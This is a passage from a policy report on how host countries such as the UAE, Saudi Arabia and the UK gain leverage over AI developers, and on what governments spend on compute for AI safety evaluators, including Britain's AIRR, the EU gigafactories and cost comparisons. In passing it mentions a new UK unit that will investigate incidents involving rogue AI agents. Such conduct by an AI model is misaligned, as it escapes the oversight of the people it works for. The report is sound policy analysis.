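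Dutch pressure through ASML would reach an AI developer slowly and indirectly. ASML sells machines to chipmakers such as TSMC. They make chips for Nvidia and others, which sell them to the cloud companies that rent capacity to OpenAI. If the Dutch government stopped exports, chipmakers would keep using the machines they already had. ASML would lose sales at once, and TSMC would suffer well before OpenAI did. Because a ban would harm so many allies, the government would find it hard to threaten one over something as narrow as early access to a model.

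The Dutch government also lacks full control over exports of Dutch chipmaking machines. *Middle power AI agency* (Brookings, 2026) explains that American export rules cover some chipmaking equipment that foreign companies make with American technology. The United States can therefore restrict some foreign-made machines itself, and it could retaliate if the Dutch withheld others. According to the paper, even a carefully framed joint project by middle powers could lead the United States to attach conditions to chip exports, tighten cloud contracts or use its security relationships to discourage members.

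Europe, Japan and South Korea together would have more leverage. They supply memory chips, wafers, optics, lithography machines and other production equipment, and American companies could not replace all of these quickly. But Brookings advises against using these supplies to apply pressure, because that would invite the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid. It prefers to treat mutual dependence as a reason for both sides to show restraint.

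Organising such a group could annoy the US government. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter about Pax Silica, an American-led AI supply chain initiative with 24 signatories. According to the draft, countries cannot combine membership with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

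ASML's position is therefore more useful for deterring extreme treatment, such as a complete cutoff of American chips and models, than for winning day-to-day favours. Chatham House cites it as an example of specialisation but gives no instance of the Dutch using it to obtain access to an AI model.

### What the countries received

The table sets the three host countries against the four things a government might want.

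| Country | Investment | Guaranteed service | Early access | Influence over design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Yes, but it also agreed to invest in the United States | Partial: deals to use OpenAI's models, with chips that depend on US approval | None reported | None reported |
| Saudi Arabia | Supplier deals and a few tenants, with much of the money from the Saudi state | Partial: local computing, with expansion that depends on US approval | None reported | None reported |
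| UK | Large pledges, with two major projects paused or without their main tenant | Partial: an agreement to use OpenAI's models in public services | Yes, with interruptions, through AISI's agreements | Advice from AISI, which developers can ignore |

Investment and service are the easiest benefits for a host country to get, because developers want to sell their models and need somewhere to run them. A country can get both without changing any of the developer's decisions, so they are weak evidence of leverage. Calling the service "guaranteed" also overstates it in all three countries, because the June 2026 export controls shut off two models worldwide overnight.

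A host with moderate leverage should be able to get early access, because granting it is a small concession for the developer. However, the developer may not be free to grant it. A host with 10% of Anthropic's capacity could have threatened to withdraw it in June or September 2026, but Anthropic would have had to weigh losing that capacity against the risk of defying the White House.

To influence how a developer designs its AI systems, a government would need to host machines that the developer used for training and could not replace for a year or more. None of these countries has come close to that position. The UAE might reach it if it finished several gigawatts of data centre capacity while power remained scarce in the United States, but its leverage would then depend on chips that it could not replace without American approval.

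Before signing an agreement, a host country could make the smaller demand that its evaluators test each new model before the developer runs it in the local data centre. This would delay each model by perhaps a few weeks in one market. Chatham House recommends writing access guarantees into bilateral agreements of this kind. The testing requirement would cover only the models the developer brought to that country, and the US government could still stop the developer from bringing them.

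## What governments have bought for evaluators, and the alternatives

Governments have committed billions to public AI computing, nearly all of it for researchers and companies. Of the programmes in the table, only Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) reserves capacity for a body that tests AI, and the government has not published how much.

| Programme | Public money | Capacity | Timing | Main users | Evaluator's share |
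|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AIRR expansion | Over £1 billion | From 21 to 420 AI exaFLOPS | By 2030 | Researchers, start-ups, public bodies | Dedicated track for AISI, size unpublished |
| UK: mixed-chip supercomputer for AIRR | £750 million | 20 to 30 megawatts | 2028 to 2030 | Researchers, with British chip makers as suppliers | Nothing beyond AISI's AIRR track |
| EU: AI gigafactories | Up to €10 billion | Up to seven projects | From about 2028 | Companies, universities, public authorities | None announced |
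| Canada: Sovereign AI Compute Strategy | Up to C$2 billion | Not fixed | In stages from 2025 | Companies and researchers | None announced |
| India: IndiaAI Mission | About $1.25 billion, including non-compute spending | Over 38,000 chips by late 2025 | Running | Start-ups, researchers, public bodies | None announced |
| US: National AI Research Resource pilot | Agency budgets and company donations | Varies | Running since 2024 | Researchers and teachers | None announced |

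### Britain's guarantee

AI safety was one of the original reasons for buying Isambard-AI. Under the grant terms in the University of Bristol's *Isambard AI Project Description*, the machine should support "research that informs frontier risk mitigation, particularly AI safety", as well as general academic work. The terms also list the government taskforce that later became AISI as an intended user.

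In its 2025 roadmap, the UK government turned this aim into a guarantee. General users apply for short projects and scientists answer themed calls, but AISI has its own track and decides how to use it. The Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British AI companies, also has its own track. The roadmap does not specify how many chips or hours AISI will get, so Parliament cannot easily check whether the government is keeping its promise.

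The AI Security Institute also claims priority access to more than £1.5 billion of compute in AIRR and the "exascale supercomputing programme". That figure is the cost of whole programmes, which AISI shares with thousands of other users. It also appears to include the planned national supercomputer in Edinburgh, which the government shelved in August 2024 and revived in June 2025. Construction began in June 2026, according to EPCC's *UK’s £750m supercomputer milestone as turf cut in Edinburgh* (2026).

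### What Britain has delivered

Isambard-AI was finished behind schedule, though quickly for a public project. The grant called for the full machine by September 2024, and regular users started in August 2025, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*.

AIRR then grew very little in its first year. In April 2026 a minister told Parliament that Isambard-AI still had about 5,448 Nvidia chips and Dawn about 1,024 Intel chips, both unchanged since launch (Hansard). By then the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had counted 38 of the 50 commitments in the government's wider AI plan as met (progress report, *AI Opportunities Action Plan*), but that count is a poor measure of computing capacity.

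The University of Bristol reports that in June Cambridge launched Zenith, a £36 million upgrade with roughly six times Dawn's performance. Its size in AI exaFLOPS can only be estimated. Sunrise, a fusion research machine with the same Cambridge-designed architecture, has 6.76 exaflops, according to Computer Weekly's *UK Atomic Energy Authority readies fusion simulation AI supercomputer*. If Zenith is about as large as Sunrise and the figures use the same measure, AIRR now has about 28 AI exaFLOPS, or 7% of its 2030 target.

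Much of the remaining growth depends on the new supercomputer in DSIT's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026). The plan is mainly industrial policy. Of the £750 million, £400 million is for specialised chips, partly to give British chip companies an early customer. A separate £18 million is for research on making AI hardware more secure. None of the plan's listed measures is specifically for AISI, but the supercomputer will be part of AIRR, so AISI's track should extend to it.

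The government had not chosen a site in July, when it published DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026). It wants the first phase, using up to 10 megawatts, to start in early 2028, and the full service to follow in the 2029–30 financial year. The full machine would draw four to six times as much power as Isambard-AI. However, prospective hosts may plan to get their security certifications as late as December 2028, months after the first phase opens, so AISI might have to keep its most sensitive work elsewhere until then. Novel chips may also be of limited use to AISI at first, because researchers have written much of their software for Nvidia chips.

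Renting could add capacity sooner. DSIT's *AIRR Expansion AI Cloud Compute* (2025) describes a planned cloud contract of up to four years, worth up to £250 million, with a fixed baseline and extra chips on demand. The service had still not started by July 2026.

The October 2026 Budget gave AISI an additional £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). This is nearly two years' worth of AISI's existing funding, but the Treasury did not say how much of it would go on compute. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that the Budget also gave £40 million to a new National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents.

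### The European gigafactories

The European Union has 19 AI factories, computing centres that offer chips and technical help to companies and researchers. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven much larger gigafactories (The Brussels Times, *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*). Bidding closed on 12 November, and the Commission expects to choose winners by early 2027. Operations should begin within 18 months of signing a contract, so most sites will probably open in 2028.

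The money also comes in stages. Up to four smaller projects can each receive €500 million from the EU, and up to three larger ones €1 billion each:

4 × €500 million + 3 × €1 billion = €5 billion

Matching money from national governments brings the total to €10 billion, but the EU grants in the first phase come to only €1 billion. This fits Stan's (2026) report in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* that only about €1 billion is committed so far. The other €20 billion in the headline figure would have to come from private investors.

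ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* reports that a smaller gigafactory must start with at least as many advanced chips as Europe's most powerful AI factory has, and later triple that number. The benchmark is probably JUPITER in Germany, which EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) lists among the world's ten most powerful systems. JUPITER has about 24,000 Grace Hopper chips, so on that benchmark a smaller gigafactory would eventually have about 72,000 advanced chips, 13 times as many as Isambard-AI. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure hardware, so the gigafactories will still depend on American suppliers.

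The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models, has no announced share of this capacity. It could get some, because public authorities are among the intended users and the EU and national governments will jointly buy computing time at the sites. So far the Commission has mainly bought expertise, which makes sense because it can test models on developers' machines. In 2025 it offered contracts worth about €9 million for outside help evaluating risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

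The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), proposed in June, is about total capacity and public purchasing. It aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years and meet the EU's needs by 2035, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act*. In March the European Commission (2026) had promised the tripling by 2030, an earlier deadline. The proposal's sovereignty tiers could also help European evaluators rent computing from operators that foreign governments cannot easily control.

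### Canada, India and the United States

Canada's compute strategy, published in December 2024, allocates up to C$700 million to commercial data centres, C$1 billion to public supercomputers and C$300 million to help companies buy computing time. It also includes a small secure facility for government and industry research. That facility could suit an evaluator, but the strategy does not reserve it for one. Canada funds its AI safety institute separately, with C$50 million over five years.

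India mostly pays for access to private companies' chips instead of building its own supercomputers. The government subsidises the hourly price for start-ups, researchers and public bodies. This approach added capacity quickly, but it leaves the machines with commercial operators. When India's cabinet approved its AI mission in 2024, it allocated 4,563 crore rupees (about $550 million) to computing and about 20 crore ($2.5 million), or 0.2% of the mission's total budget, to "safe and trusted AI".

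The American pilot gives researchers time on government supercomputers and on commercial services that companies donate. Safe and trustworthy AI was one of its first research themes, so academics can use the pilot to study how to test models. The government's evaluator, CAISI, has no announced share of this compute. CAISI probably has less need of a share than AISI does, because Anthropic has promised the US government compute for testing.

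### What £50 million buys

Suppose a government has £50 million to spend on evaluation over three years. It could buy AI chips, rent them, hire people or pay developers to run their models. At $1.30 to the pound, the comparison uses these assumptions:

- An H100-class chip costs $45,000 installed, including its share of the building and network. This is about 40% more than the estimated cost at Colossus 2, because a small buyer would get worse prices.
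- Each chip and its cooling draw 0.9 kilowatts, electricity costs 20p per kilowatt-hour, and the machine needs 15 engineers at £100,000 a year each.
- A rented chip costs $4 an hour.
- An evaluator's technical employee costs £150,000 a year, including overheads.
- Tokens from a closed model cost $2.30 per million, as in AISI's December test.

| Purchase | Amount over three years |
|---|---|
| Owned chips | About 1,150 chips, or up to 30 million chip-hours |
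| Rented chips | About 16 million chip-hours, or 620 chips running constantly |
| Technical staff | About 110 people |
| Tokens from closed models | About 28 trillion |

Owning appears to provide almost twice as many chip-hours as renting, but only if the machine is available from the first day. To match the rented hours within three years, it would have to run for about 19 months. Isambard-AI took roughly 22 months from the start of its grant to its first regular users. At that pace, a new machine would run for only 14 months of the three years and provide about 12 million chip-hours. The owner would keep the chips afterwards, though, and could probably use them for several more years. A long rental contract might lower the price of renting, and at $2.50 an hour the budget would buy 26 million chip-hours.

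The staff option would roughly double AISI's technical team, which has just over 100 people. Hiring may be the better use of the money when a shortage of people limits the work. More chips would not have shortened the work of building AISI's hardest simulated network, which took months, or prevented its July 2026 incident.

Governments can also contract for some expertise. A DSIT procurement notice values one AISI contract for research and evaluations at £5 million. DSIT's *AISI Evaluation Sourcing Fund Administration* lists another, for obtaining tests from outside groups, at £2.3 million.

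The last row of the table matters most for closed models. The 28 trillion tokens would cover about 565 of the 50-billion-token evaluations described earlier, but only five or six evaluations that use 5 trillion tokens each.

Developers sometimes pay for the computing. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models, twice the government's £100 million for the lab. The lab will use AI to detect biological threats, so the credits are not for testing the models. A similar gift to an evaluator would save a lot of money, but it would make the evaluator dependent on the companies it was testing.

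### Ageing machines and competing users

Public supercomputers age quickly. Isambard-AI's initial grant runs to December 2029, when its generation of chips will be more than six years old. The UK government said in its roadmap that most of the country's public research systems would reach the end of their lives within 18 months. A cloud customer can move to newer chips when its contract allows, but replacing a public machine requires a new budget, a site and a supplier.

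Old chips are less of a problem for some of AISI's work than for a company training frontier models. They can run experiments on small models, and a few dozen are enough to run a leading open-weight model. Old machines still need constant maintenance. In *Node to Node*, a Bristol Centre for Supercomputing podcast marking Isambard-AI's first year, the machine's founder, Simon McIntosh-Smith, says that software flaws attackers could use are now discovered almost weekly, because AI has become good at finding them.

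Competition for time is the larger problem. By mid-2026 Isambard-AI had up to 4,000 users and about 1,000 projects. If all its chips ran all year, it would provide:

5,448 chips × 8,760 hours = 47.7 million chip-hours

An equal share would be only five or six chips per project. Some users get far more. UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity* invited scientists to apply for between 200,000 and 1 million chip-hours on Isambard-AI and Dawn. The Sovereign AI Unit can give start-ups up to 1 million hours each on Isambard-AI, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. Computer Weekly's *UK’s Sovereign AI supports supercomputing and drug discovery AI startups* reports that the unit's first awards went to six companies. If all six received the maximum, they would use 13% of a year's capacity.

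AISI's dedicated track is therefore valuable even though it adds no chips. A tenth of Isambard-AI over three years would be about 14 million chip-hours, which would cost £44 million to rent at $4 an hour. The track would also spare AISI from competing with cancer researchers and start-ups whenever it needed to run an urgent experiment.

Supporters of public machines reply that guaranteed capacity matters most when an evaluator cannot buy it elsewhere. McIntosh-Smith cites the sudden loss of access to AI models in 2026 as a reason for governments to be able to produce and run AI themselves. He has a stake in the argument because he runs the Bristol centre. His example also concerns closed models, which Isambard-AI could not have run.

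The reply is stronger for research on open-weight models. A contract for reserved cloud capacity could protect AISI almost as well as owning a machine in a commercial shortage, but a British-run machine would be safer in a political dispute like the six-month cutoff described earlier. This supports having perhaps several hundred guaranteed, British-run chips and renting more capacity for busy periods, but it does not require hundreds of AI exaFLOPS.

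### Sharing with allies

Allied evaluators could also save money by sharing machines, tests or results. Britain already shares supercomputers through EuroHPC, the European partnership behind the AI factories. Britain's roadmap says membership gives its researchers access to some of the world's largest machines, and mentions newer collaborations with Canada and France. These arrangements are for research in general, so they do not guarantee evaluators computing time when they need it.

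Evaluators have mostly shared knowledge instead. In March 2026 a minister told Parliament that AISI works with international partners to share information on the latest AI capabilities (Hansard). In July, AISI and CAISI went further and published a joint assessment of Kimi K3.

The international network of AI safety institutes, which ten members launched in November 2024, has also run joint tests. In one, members tested two open-weight models in ten languages. Members contributed language skills that no single institute had, and none needed a national supercomputer to take part. Open weights made the work easier because no developer had to approve each institute's access.

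Sharing is especially useful for countries with small institutes. Australia's institute has less funding than its peers and was still recruiting staff when AAP reported on it. The Australian MP Kate Chaney has proposed giving the institute A$100 million a year, or about 0.01% of the federal budget (Chaney (2026), in *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*). Even with that money, Australia would have little reason to spend months building its own version of every AISI test.

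Sharing results on closed models is harder. A developer may let AISI test an unreleased model on condition that it keeps the details confidential, and each additional institute that holds a secret test could leak it. An ally that receives only AISI's conclusions has to trust AISI's methods. In September 2026, AISI had no findings of its own on Mythos 5.1 to share, so allies that relied on it for early warning would have had none either.
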